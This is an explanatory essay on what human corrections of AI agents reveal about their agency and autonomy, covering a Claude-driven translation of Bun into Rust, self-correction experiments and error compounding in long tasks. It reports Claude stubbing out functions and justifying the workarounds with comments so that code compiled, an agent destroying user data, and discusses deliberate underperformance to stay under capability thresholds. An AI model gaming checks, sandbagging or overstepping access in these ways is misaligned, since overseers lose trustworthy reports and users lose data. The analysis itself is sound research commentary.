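# What a model's dependence on human correction shows about its agency and autonomy

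## What a human correction can and cannot show

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools over many steps to complete a task. Agents now write software, analyse data and operate web browsers, but their users still have to check the work and often correct it. Whether this shows that agents have no goals, or no real autonomy, depends on why the person had to step in, and a correction alone rarely reveals the reason.

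### A correction in the Bun project

In May 2026 the software engineer Jarred Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, a 535,496-line program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes up to 64 copies of Claude working at a time over 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he is not a neutral source, though his account is fairly frank about what went wrong.

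At one point the compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program and rejects code that breaks the language's rules, listed about 16,000 errors. Sumner asked Claude to get every part of the code to compile. In some places Claude did this by replacing a function that failed to compile with a stub, a placeholder that compiles but does none of the function's work, and it added long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner then told the copies of Claude that reviewed the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it. A few hours later, Claude had stopped adding stubs.

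That edit was a correction, meaning a person's intervention that changes what an AI system is doing or has produced. Verification is finding out whether a piece of work is right, without repairing it. Much of the verification in the Bun project came from outside checks, meaning checks by something other than the system that did the work. These included the compiler, a test suite with about a million assertions, and Sumner's own reading of a good deal of the code. Self-correction is a model's revision of its own answer with no new information from outside. Claude would have corrected itself if it had reread a stub unprompted and written the real function. The reviewing copies of Claude are a borderline case. They ran on the same model as the copies that wrote the code, but each saw only the proposed change, without the reasoning behind it, and was told to assume that the code was wrong.

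Agency is the capacity to choose and carry out actions in pursuit of goals. Claude had some agency by this definition, since it chose how to clear each error. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system uses its abilities to reach a given goal. The stubs raise doubt about Claude's goal-directedness, because it could evidently write working functions but did not always do so at first.

Autonomous capability is what a system can complete without human help, while granted autonomy is how far people allow it to work without their involvement. Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute at its peak. Sumner granted it a fair amount of autonomy, but monitored the work for most of the 11 days, forbade certain commands and kept the decision to merge the result. Nobody knows how much Claude could have completed without monitoring, because nobody tried it.

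Researchers often express autonomous capability as a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. Sumner estimates that the translation would have taken three engineers about a year, but one success under close supervision does not establish a success rate, so it does not show that Claude has a time horizon of three engineer-years. Time horizons matter partly because a developer's safety policy may call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of ability, called capability thresholds. A developer who thought Claude needed the new rule because it could not do the work might place the model below a threshold. That inference would be unfounded if the rule only clarified what the engineer had meant by getting the code to compile.

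### Why agency and autonomy come apart

The field has no settled vocabulary for agency and autonomy. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found that researchers apply the word "agent" to systems with quite different abilities. Lassiter and Bent treat autonomy and goal-directed behaviour as separate dimensions, and they note that, historically, a system did not have to pursue goals independently to be called an agent.

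*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes agency from autonomy. It defines agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, using "intention" loosely for whatever prompts an action. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, which makes autonomy a developer's decision, and grades it in five levels. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background of an application, unsupervised, has little agency and much autonomy. Another agent, which has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback, has more agency and less autonomy.

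A trainee surgeon is a good human parallel. A senior surgeon stands at the table, can stop the operation at any moment, and sometimes takes over the instrument, so the trainee has very little autonomy. But the trainee still chooses each movement to help the patient recover, and the senior surgeon's interventions don't show that the trainee has no goals.

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, argue that agency and autonomy are coupled in practice. The more independently an agent works, the fewer chances people have to catch its errors, so a careful organisation will limit what it can do. Their argument is about which deployments are workable, so the two concepts remain distinct. It also gives a further reason not to read supervision as a sign of weak agency. An agent that only reads new legislation and posts summaries can safely run alone, while an agent that updates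 official records will have a person triggering or approving its steps. The agent with more power to act will therefore have more human intervention in its logs. Safin and Balta say that lower autonomy "is not a deficiency".

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, treat autonomy as depending on both self-directedness (freedom from outside control, including the choice of goals and means) and self-sufficiency, which correspond roughly to granted autonomy and autonomous capability. They told people a fictional story in which an AI hacks bank accounts, with about 50 people reading each version, and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how far the user and the AI had each caused the losses. When the user chose both the goal and the method, people rated the user 82 and the AI 62. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose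 to hack banks, they rated the AI 80 and the user 51. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no significant difference. These are lay judgements about invented events and cannot establish what any system is. Still, they suggest that saying an agent "only does what someone asked" is much less convincing once the agent picks the means, as coding agents routinely do.

### The inference in premises

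The argument from correction to a lack of goals is better than its usual one-line version. At its best it runs as follows:

1. A system that pursues a goal keeps track of whether its actions bring the goal closer, and changes them when they do not.
2. So if such a system has the ability, the information and the permission to repair a failure, it will usually notice the failure and repair it without being told.
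3. This system had the ability, the information and the permission, and a person still had to find and repair its failures.
4. So the system pursues no goal, or pursues one only weakly.

The argument fails without the clause about ability, information and permission, because a system can make a mistake even when it has the right goal. A beginner at chess who loses a queen, for example, wants to win but did not see the threat. The clause makes the argument reasonable, but whoever uses it then has to show that the system had all three.

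The opening premise has theoretical support. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as, roughly, a system that would behave differently if its behaviour had different effects on the world. A chess program would meet this definition, but a thermometer would not. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) treats continuing adjustment to the gap between expected and actual outcomes as part of solving problems, as opposed to having them solved by chance or by someone else.

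But neither account fully supports the argument. Adapting to a change in what one's actions do is a weaker requirement than noticing each failure as it occurs. Chai and Railton list goal-directedness, self-monitoring, learning from feedback and autonomy as separate capacities, each of which comes in degrees. Their example of a simple agent is a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and switches itself on when dust builds up. If it gets stuck under a sofa, it may well wait there until someone pulls it out. It monitors itself badly, but it was still cleaning the floor before it got stuck.

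Something similar may be true of much more capable systems. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) sent email, ran commands and managed files on their own, but did not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when to defer to their owner. It seems more natural to describe them as pursuing a task with poor knowledge of their own limits than as pursuing nothing.

The largest body of evidence appears at first to support the claim that agents leave their failures for people to fix. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions recorded between September 2024 and April 2026 and identified 16,118 episodes in which the agent and developer were misaligned. The logs show how 1,504 of these ended. In 91%, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected, in about 6% the developer took over, and in 3% the agent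 corrected itself.

Tang and colleagues counted an episode only if it surfaced through a developer's correction or pushback, so the 3% is not a rate of self-correction. Errors that an agent repaired before anyone objected would normally be missing from the data. Within the sample, agents themselves fixed about 20% of the episodes involving malformed commands and similar slips, which the computer reports immediately. Whether an agent repairs a failure seems to depend a good deal on whether something alerts it to the failure.

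### Three conclusions that people draw

Readers move from corrections to at least three different claims, and the evidence bears on each differently.

*Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) reports critics who hold that systems built on language models lack "true autonomy" and any goal-directedness independent of their prompts. Chai and Railton note that people set most of the goals and that current agents choose mainly their sub-goals and plans. But the need for correction is little evidence about whether a system pursues goals. An employee who needs occasional correction can still pursue an employer's goal with great determination.

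Some scepticism about models' agency does not rest on human corrections. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models lack the kind of agency that moral responsibility requires, because their apparent intentionality derives from learned data and they do not own their outputs as commitments. Even a model that never made a mistake would fail this standard, so a record of human corrections is not evidence for or against the argument.

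Corrections are more relevant to another conclusion people draw, that agents have little autonomous capability. Early users told Fortune (2026) that autonomy was fragile and took a lot of work to manage, and that agents often needed constant monitoring and intervention. A run that a person had to rescue was not an unaided success, but it shows a limit only for that system with those instructions and tools. Users also often step in before finding out whether the agent would have recovered.

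The last and weakest conclusion is that a system needing this much help poses little danger. In 90.5% of the episodes Tang and colleagues studied, the developer lost only effort or trust, but they warn that this doesn't show the agents are inherently safe, because developers contained the errors before they spread. In one session, an agent changed the configuration of a system holding user accounts, destroyed existing user data, and then attempted a change that would have deleted the accounts again. The developer had to recover the earlier state by hand. An agent needs access and some competence to do damage, but it doesn't need to be good enough to finish its task, and being unable to tell when it has gone wrong makes it more dangerous.

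### Six causes of a correction

If the inference depends on why a person stepped in, it helps to list the possible reasons and the test that would identify each. In the table, "sandbox" means an isolated copy of the working environment where mistakes do no harm.

| Cause | What it implies about agency | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | Little either way; it limits autonomous capability | Supply information, permission and effort together and see whether the failure remains |
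| Missing information about what the person wants | Nothing, if the agent had no way to know or ask | State the preference at the outset and run the task again |
| Missing permission | Nothing about the system; it reflects granted autonomy | Lift the restriction in a sandbox |
| Ability left unused | Weak goal-directedness on this task | Raise the effort, with more reasoning time or an order to check, and add no new facts |
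| A rule that a person must sign off | Nothing; the pause comes whatever the quality of the work | Waive the rule on a copy of the task and score the unreviewed result |
| Deliberate underperformance | Considerable agency, in the service of another goal | Change what poor work earns and see whether the results change |

Agents often lack information they need, and this is easy to mistake for incompetence. Tang and colleagues describe a session in which an agent asked for pagination built an endlessly scrolling page when the developer wanted numbered pages. A human contractor might have done the same. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers said they watched their agents' output and intervened when needed. The most common reason, which 65% gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction. That figure includes both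 cases where the instructions were vague and cases where the agent misread clear ones. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates the users of coding agents, sensibly counts a message as pushback if the person corrects, interrupts or redirects the agent because of its work, but not if the person only adds information that the agent could not have had.

A gap in the instructions only partly excuses an agent's mistake, because agents can ask questions. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, includes one in which an agent paused to offer its user a choice of workflows. Safin and Balta call a pause that the agent initiates "escalation" and recommend it for ambiguous or contradictory inputs. An agent that could have seen the gap but guessed anyway has some responsibility for the result.

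Sign-off rules and missing permissions both come from the people around the agent. An agent without a password cannot log in, however persistently it tries. Under a sign-off rule, the agent can do all of the work, and then a person reviews it. Safin and Balta describe a "checkpoint" as a pause that happens at a fixed step regardless of the output's quality or the agent's confidence. If the reviewer approves the work unchanged, nothing has been corrected, though a careless count of human interventions would include the review. Some people want such pauses however good agents get. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) argues that agents will always need human oversight because failures arise whenever a system turns a goal into a plan and a plan into actions, and that better agents will still fail, but less often.

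Unused ability is the cause that counts most directly against goal-directedness, which is usually measured by comparing a system's performance with what its abilities allow. In a second session from *SWE-chat*, a user asked for a change to a README file, the text file that introduces a software project. The agent began running installation commands instead, so the user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. This is close to a natural experiment because the repetition added no new facts. If the agent then edited the file, it had been able to do so from the start.

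If a system underperforms deliberately, perhaps to keep its score under a capability threshold, its need for correction is evidence for agency rather than against it, because the system is choosing its actions with some care. Deliberate underperformance also makes the other tests unreliable. More reasoning time will not improve the work of a system that is aiming for a poor result, so from the outside it looks as if the system lacks the ability.

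Logs of ordinary use rarely separate these causes. Tang and colleagues had a language model assign one or more causes to each episode. It attributed 15% of episodes to underspecified instructions and 36% to a failure to follow an instruction the agent had clearly received, and in 27% the log did not reveal the cause. The 36% is a residual category that could contain missing ability and unused ability in any proportion. The judgements are also unreliable, since two human annotators agreed on the cause only 65% of the time, and the model matched their reconciled answers 72% of the time.

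The Bun stubs show that a single well-described case can narrow the explanations for a failure without settling on one. The new rule contained no information about Rust, so missing ability is a poor explanation. Missing information is a better one, since "get it to compile" does not literally forbid stubs. But the project's written aim was a faithful translation, and an empty function is not one, which suggests that Claude had the ability and did not use it. Sumner both stated a preference and had the reviewers enforce it, so his edit does not show which of these two explanations is right. Telling the copies that wrote the code about the preference, while leaving the reviewers' instructions unchanged, would have helped distinguish them.

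### A worked example with probabilities

We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a correction should change our minds. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) applies the rule to a similar question, calculating the probability that a system is an "agent" or a "device" from its behaviour alone. The paper describes a device by a direct mapping from inputs to outputs and an agent by the function it optimises. It illustrates the method with an object moving around a toy grid. The numbers below are also only illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real coding agent.

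Suppose that a system is as likely as not to be goal-directed, and that on some task a person will need to correct a goal-directed system with probability 0.6 and one that is not goal-directed with probability 0.8. A correction occurs. The probability that the system is goal-directed becomes

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 0.43.

It has moved from 0.50 to 0.43. Corrections are common under both hypotheses, so seeing one says little.

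Now suppose that the experimenter supplies the missing information and permission and runs the task again. Let the probability that a correction is needed both times be 0.15 for a goal-directed system and 0.6 for the other kind. If the corrections persist, the calculation from the original even odds is

(0.5 × 0.15) / (0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.075 / 0.375 = 0.20.

That is a substantial shift, and nearly all of it comes from the second run. The same assumptions also apply if the corrections stop. The probability of a correction that then disappears is 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45 for the goal-directed system and 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.20 for the other, so the probability that the system is goal-directed becomes 0.45 / 0.65, or about 0.69. A correction that goes away once the person explains what they wanted is therefore mild evidence for goal-directedness, though people tend to take it as evidence against.

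Corrections are not independent, so counting them as if they were overstates the evidence. Ten independent corrections would lower the probability from 0.50 to about 0.05. But Tang and colleagues found that a session with at least one episode of misalignment was followed by another such session in the same repository 52% of the time, against 34% after a clean session. The same vague instructions or awkward codebase can produce a long run of corrections, which is closer to one observation than to ten.

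The 0.15 also depends on the task being within the system's ability. If the task is too hard, corrections will persist almost every time whether or not the system is goal-directed, so the two probabilities will be nearly equal and the answer will stay close to 0.50. The stronger result therefore requires first establishing that the system could have done the task.

A more basic objection is that the calculation assumes behaviour could in principle show whether a system is goal-directed. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a mathematical treatment of what it means to regard a system as if it were an agent, questions this assumption, because the same behaviour can generally be interpreted as the work of an agent in many ways, and adopting any of these interpretations is optional. On that view, the 0.20 would describe how well a goal-based explanation fits the system's record, and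 there might be no further fact about whether the system is goal-directed.

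## How well models find and fix their own errors

An agent that leaves a mistake for its user to fix may have failed to detect that anything was wrong, to locate the mistake, or to repair it. The user often can't tell which. An agent that writes good functions but never notices when one is broken leaves its user the same broken function as an incompetent agent would. Researchers have separated these steps mainly by using short problems with known answers, so that they can choose how much of the answer to reveal.

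### Revising with and without an answer key

The best-known experiment of this kind is now dated, but it shaped the later debate. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a model a question, asked it to review its own answer for problems, and then asked it to answer again using the review, for up to two rounds. The questions came from three standard sets: GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts, which the models had to answer from memory).

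The experiment had two versions. In one, the researchers compared each answer with the correct one and stopped as soon as the model was right, so the model revised only wrong answers. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. Only the second version tests self-correction, because in the first the model benefits from outside information, the answer key. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the two models tested in both versions.

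| Model and questions | First answer | After two rounds, no answer key | After revision with answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

Every score rose with the answer key and fell without it. Two other models, tested only without the key, also got worse. GPT-4-Turbo fell from 91.5 to 90.0 on the mathematics problems, and Llama-2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0 to 36.5. The researchers tried three wordings of the review request on these two models, and none improved their scores.

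Some of the drops are too small to mean much. Apart from GPT-3.5, the models answered only 200 questions from each set (100 for HotpotQA), so GPT-4-Turbo got only three fewer mathematics questions right. GPT-4 got 13 fewer right on the same problems, which is harder to dismiss. GPT-3.5's large drop on CommonSenseQA is probably partly due to the multiple-choice format. The wrong options are often related to the question, and Huang and colleagues think that the request to review biased the model towards one of them.

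The gains with the answer key also overstate how well the models correct themselves. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so guessing at random among the untried options would fix half of the wrong answers in two rounds. GPT-3.5 fixed 57% of its wrong answers, and GPT-4, which tended to stick with its first choice, fixed only 19%. Much of the improvement therefore came from the key, and little came from insight into the errors.

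Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a mistake.

### When revision pays

All four of those models are obsolete, but the balance between spoiled and fixed answers matters for any model. Let p be the share of questions that a model answers correctly at the first try, f the probability that revision spoils a right answer, and g the probability that revision fixes a wrong one. After one round, the share of right answers is

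p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g,

so revision changes accuracy by (1 − p)g − pf. It helps only when (1 − p)g exceeds pf, or equivalently when p is below g / (g + f).

Suppose a model corrects 30% of its wrong answers (g = 0.30) and changes 2% of its right answers to wrong ones (f = 0.02). If its initial accuracy is p = 0.60, it gains 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.120 and loses 0.60 × 0.02 = 0.012, so its accuracy rises by 10.8 percentage points. If it starts at p = 0.95, it gains 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015 and loses 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019, so its accuracy falls by 0.4 points. Checking leaves accuracy unchanged when p = 0.30 / 0.32, or about 0.94. The same checking skill helps the weaker model but harms the stronger one because the stronger model has few wrong answers to fix and many right ones to spoil.

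To fix a wrong answer, a model has to flag it and then repair it. If it flags 60% of its wrong answers and repairs half of those, g is 0.30. A model spoils a right answer when it raises a false alarm and then changes the answer to a wrong one. If it flags 4% of its right answers and spoils half of those, f is 0.02. At p = 0.95, revision then gains 1.5 percentage points of accuracy and loses 1.9. If the model halves its false alarms and improves in no other way, the loss falls to 0.95 points and revision raises accuracy overall.

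An answer key removes false alarms, so f is zero and revision cannot lower the score, however poor the repairs are. This is why every entry in the last column of the table is higher than the score for the first answer. A reliable test suite does much the same for a coding agent.

Both f and g will vary with the model. A stronger model may well raise fewer false alarms, but its remaining errors are likely to be the ones it finds hardest to see. The arithmetic therefore shows how good a strong model's checking has to be, not that revision must harm it. At p = 0.99 and g = 0.30, revision improves accuracy only if it spoils fewer than about three in every thousand right answers.

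To be worthwhile, revision also has to improve answers more than other uses of the same computing time would. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers to the mathematics problems. After two rounds, and nine responses in all, the copies scored 83.0, up from 76.7 for a single answer. A majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2. Voting works without any ability to detect errors, as long as the model's right answers agree with each other more often than its wrong ones do.

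### Locating a mistake and repairing it

The answer key in that experiment combined several things, so the results could not show which part of the process the models were failing at. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested finding and fixing errors separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that PaLM 2, a Google model, had written for five kinds of simple puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or keeping track of objects as people swap them. For four of the puzzles, people with no special expertise marked the first wrong step in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly.

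The researchers then asked five models to name the first wrong step or say there wasn't one. GPT-4 did best, but it was right only 53% of the time. When it reasoned about each step before judging it, it scored 91% on the object-tracking puzzles but only 10% on a set of logical deductions.

Tyen and colleagues also tested whether the models could tell if a final answer was right, which was not much easier. They used a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. Calling every answer wrong scores 78 on this measure, because most answers in the collection were wrong. GPT-4, judging one step at a time, scored between 76 and 86 depending on the puzzle.

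The models' accuracy on solutions without mistakes fell considerably as they went from giving one verdict on the whole solution to giving a reasoned verdict on every step. Tyen and colleagues suggest this is because each extra check is another chance to find fault. For example, if each check has a 2% chance of a false alarm, a correct solution with 12 steps has about a 21% chance of at least one. Telling a model to check its work more thoroughly can therefore make its work worse.

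To test repair, the researchers supplied the location of the first mistake by cutting the solution off just before it. PaLM 2 then rewrote the wrong step until it produced something different, in up to eight tries, and finished the solution from there. This fixed 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle. Doing the same from a random place fixed 5% to 22%, so knowing the location at least roughly doubled the success rate.

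The paper's title somewhat overstates the models' ability, since most wrong answers stayed wrong even when the error's location was supplied. But the procedure was crude. PaLM 2 was never told what was wrong with the step, so the experiment may well understate how much it could have corrected with a fuller explanation.

Even when PaLM 2 was given the correct location of a mistake, revision could spoil a right answer, because some solutions contained a mistake and still ended correctly. In one, the model left the word "hypochlorite" out of its sorted list at the fourth step but included it in the right place in the final answer. On the object-tracking puzzles, revision fixed 44% of wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of right ones. Tyen and colleagues calculate that a model starting at 50% accuracy on these puzzles would rise to 68.6%, while one starting at 99% would fall to 92.8%. The break-even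 point is about 87%, but this estimate is imprecise because the 6.7% represents only three solutions out of 45.

Models still had difficulty locating errors two years later. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to find where a student's solution to a mathematics problem went wrong, even when they were also given a correct reference solution. The reference makes it easy to detect that the student made an error, because the two final answers differ. It helps less with locating the error, since a student can take a valid route that looks nothing like the reference before making a mistake.

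### Whether a model can supply its own check

Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can produce the right answer through self-correction didn't produce it the first time. One reply is that recognising an error can be easier than avoiding it. Finding the two prime factors of a large number can take a huge amount of computation, while multiplying them to check takes almost none. A model might then catch errors that it could not have avoided. But how much easier checking is varies greatly between tasks, and for some tasks it may not be easier at all. Checking a long chain of deductions, for instance, can take as much reasoning as writing it.

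In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of the research, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found no reliable evidence that models could improve their answers on general tasks just by criticising them when prompted. The exceptions were tasks well suited to self-correction, such as those where the answer breaks into separate parts. For example, a model that has listed ten cities on a river can check each city in turn, which is easier than compiling the list.

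Earlier papers often reported success, but the survey gives two reasons to doubt them. Some used correct answers to guide the revision, though these aren't available in real use. Others started from a weaker first attempt than the model could have produced. Huang and colleagues re-examined one such case, a writing task with constraints on the content. With the original instructions, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. But the first request had left out information about the task that the revision request included, so the improvement didn't show that the model could catch its own errors. When the researchers added that information to the first request, the first attempt scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

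These results lend some support to a stronger position, that a language model can propose answers but something outside it has to verify them. Kamoi and colleagues found that revision works well where reliable outside feedback exists, such as the output of a program the model has just written. They concluded that revision is limited by the feedback rather than by the model's ability to act on it, which agrees with what Tyen and colleagues found for puzzles.

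But training can improve verification, so the evidence doesn't show that models are incapable of it in principle. The survey reports that models can correct themselves after training for it on large amounts of data, though it found little research on whether small amounts would be enough. In a modest experiment, Tyen and colleagues trained a much smaller version of PaLM 2 to locate mistakes in four of their five puzzles and tested it on the fifth, holding out each puzzle in turn. It beat the larger version, which had no such training, on four of the five. On one puzzle its accuracy was 34%, against 11% for the larger version, but that was still well short of the 60% to 70% at which, they estimate, revision starts to do more good than harm on most of the puzzles.

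Training of this kind also blurs the line between self-correction and an outside check. A separate model that reviews the first model's work is an outside check, but if a developer trains the same skill into the first model, or packages the two models as one product, the product corrects itself. The difference will not matter to a user who never has to step in, and someone who counts human corrections will get the same number either way.

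More recent results are mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) introduced CorrectBench, a benchmark that compares correction methods on everyday reasoning, mathematics and code. The methods improved accuracy, especially on complex problems, and combining them improved it further but took longer. However, simply asking a model to reason step by step was competitive with the more elaborate methods. Some of the methods tested use outside feedback or special training, so the overall gain doesn't contradict the earlier negative findings about models working alone.

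CorrectBench also found that extra rounds of correction did little for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering (the paper's example is DeepSeek-V3). The arithmetic predicts this for models with few errors left to fix. Another possible explanation is that such models have already done much of their checking. A reasoning model often drafts a solution, checks it and starts again before it gives an answer. Its first answer then includes self-correction that the 2023 experiments would have measured as a second round. A test that only compares the first answer with later ones will miss this earlier correction.

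### Judging work that has no answer key

In all of these experiments the researchers knew the right answer, even when they hid it from the model, but much of the work people would like to hand to agents has no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, where the best available standard is the opinion of experienced researchers. The test covers verification but not repair. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals and was one of the models that judged them, so its result comes close to a measure of self-assessment. Its score was within the range that chance would produce.

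Ten researchers scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers rating each one. They worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from the 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, narrowly above chance. The other models scored as low as 41%, and none did better than chance could explain. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

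Some of the errors were systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the probability that a model gave to its preference by as much as 25 percentage points. The models were also told not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but when both proposals came from the same question, they seemed to base 42% of their judgements on this. Hiding the question improved their accuracy on those pairs by 17 points.

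This bias may account for much of Fable 5's shortfall. Its rankings matched the researchers' on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, its rankings matched on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs. Random guessing would have matched on about half, so the lower rate suggests that Fable 5 distinguished between the proposals but often ranked them by the wrong standard, though 18 pairs is a very small sample.

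There is also some reason to doubt the human figure. Before the discussions, researchers who rated the same proposals agreed 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Agreement became clearly better than chance only after discussion, and only where the researchers reported strong confidence. Some of the mistakes the discussions fixed were mundane, such as one researcher having misread a proposal. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* (2026), a commenter objected that the models had no comparable chance to discuss their judgements. One of the benchmark's creators accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. So people, too, are poor at detecting errors in this kind of work when they judge alone and quickly.

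A model that is good at producing work does not seem to be automatically good at judging it. Baig and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents.

### Whether a missing error signal means a missing goal

The argument that models lack goals because they depend on correction assumes that a goal-directed system will usually notice its failures if it has the ability, information and permission to deal with them. These experiments suggest that noticing errors is itself an ability, which models can lack even when they are quite good at the task. A system that fails to notice an error therefore doesn't meet the argument's conditions, and we can't use the argument to conclude anything about its goals.

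On the mathematics problems, GPT-4 finished at 97.5 in one version of the experiment and 89.0 in the other. The model was the same in both, but the versions differed in which answers the researchers sent back for revision. In the higher-scoring version, they used an answer key to choose them. If the lower score showed that GPT-4 lacked the goal of answering correctly, the higher score should show that it had the goal, but the researchers' use of an answer key can hardly have given GPT-4 that goal.

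A system can also detect errors without having goals. The compiler in the Bun project detected thousands of errors, but nobody would say that it wanted the program to work. Conversely, a writer may badly want a page without errors and still miss a typo on the fifth reading.

Fable 5's agreement with the researchers rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, with no new facts. This gives some support to a defender of the argument, who could reply that the models had some of the ability but failed to use it. But the person running the model chooses the effort setting, so a low score at low effort is at least partly a result of how much reasoning that person allowed. It is therefore weak evidence about what the model was pursuing. The other models did not improve consistently with more effort, which points to a missing ability or a mistaken standard.

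Fable 5's results on proposals from the same question suggest that it may instead have ranked them by how well they answered the question. If so, it was applying a definite standard, though not the one in its instructions. A person would still have to correct its rankings, but the correction would be evidence that the model had pursued the wrong goal rather than no goal.

It would be more damaging if a model detected and located an error, could repair it, and still left it alone. Experiments that score only final answers cannot show how often this happens, because they do not record what the model detected along the way. The stubs in the Bun project are better evidence, because Claude's comments defending them suggest that it had detected a problem. Failure to detect an error therefore probably does not explain those stubs, though Claude may have misunderstood what Sumner wanted.

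## How uncorrected errors build up in long tasks

An undetected mistake in a long task can ruin everything that depends on it, so an agent that gets nearly every step right may still rarely complete the task. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, observed that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps.

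### The arithmetic of dependent steps

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and any uncorrected error ruins the result, then its chance of completing an n-step task without correction is pⁿ. With p = 0.99 and n = 100, that is about 37%.

If a checker finds and repairs four fifths of the errors, the rate of surviving errors falls from 1% to 0.2% a step, and the chance of success rises to 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%. The checker could be a person, a test suite or the agent itself. The agent is no better at the steps than before, and the checker makes less than one repair per run on average.

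| Dependent steps | Success with no checker | Success when a checker repairs four fifths of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 82% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 37% |

Nearly two in three of the unchecked agent's 100-step runs fail, even though it gets 99 steps in 100 right. A person who sees only the results, and not the logs, can tell very little about how much of the work the agent could do.

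This holds only if the steps depend on each other. If the same agent renames 100 unrelated files, it will get about 99 right, and its user will fix the other one. Comparing how much correction two agents need is therefore misleading if only one of them worked on a task whose steps depended on each other.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to ask how long a task an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s. The answer is

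H = ln(s) / ln(p).

An agent that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.5%, it has the same chance of completing 138 steps, and at 99.8%, the rate with the checker, 346. The improvement from 99% to 99.5% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task the agent can do.

### When one error leads to the next

Sinha and colleagues used the independence assumption only as an illustration, then tested it. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and state the new total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so a failure must come from carrying out the steps.

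The first models tested had between 4 and 32 billion parameters and answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. If the error rate were constant, the model would have to be right only about 95% of the time on each turn to produce that result, and its first-turn accuracy was clearly higher.

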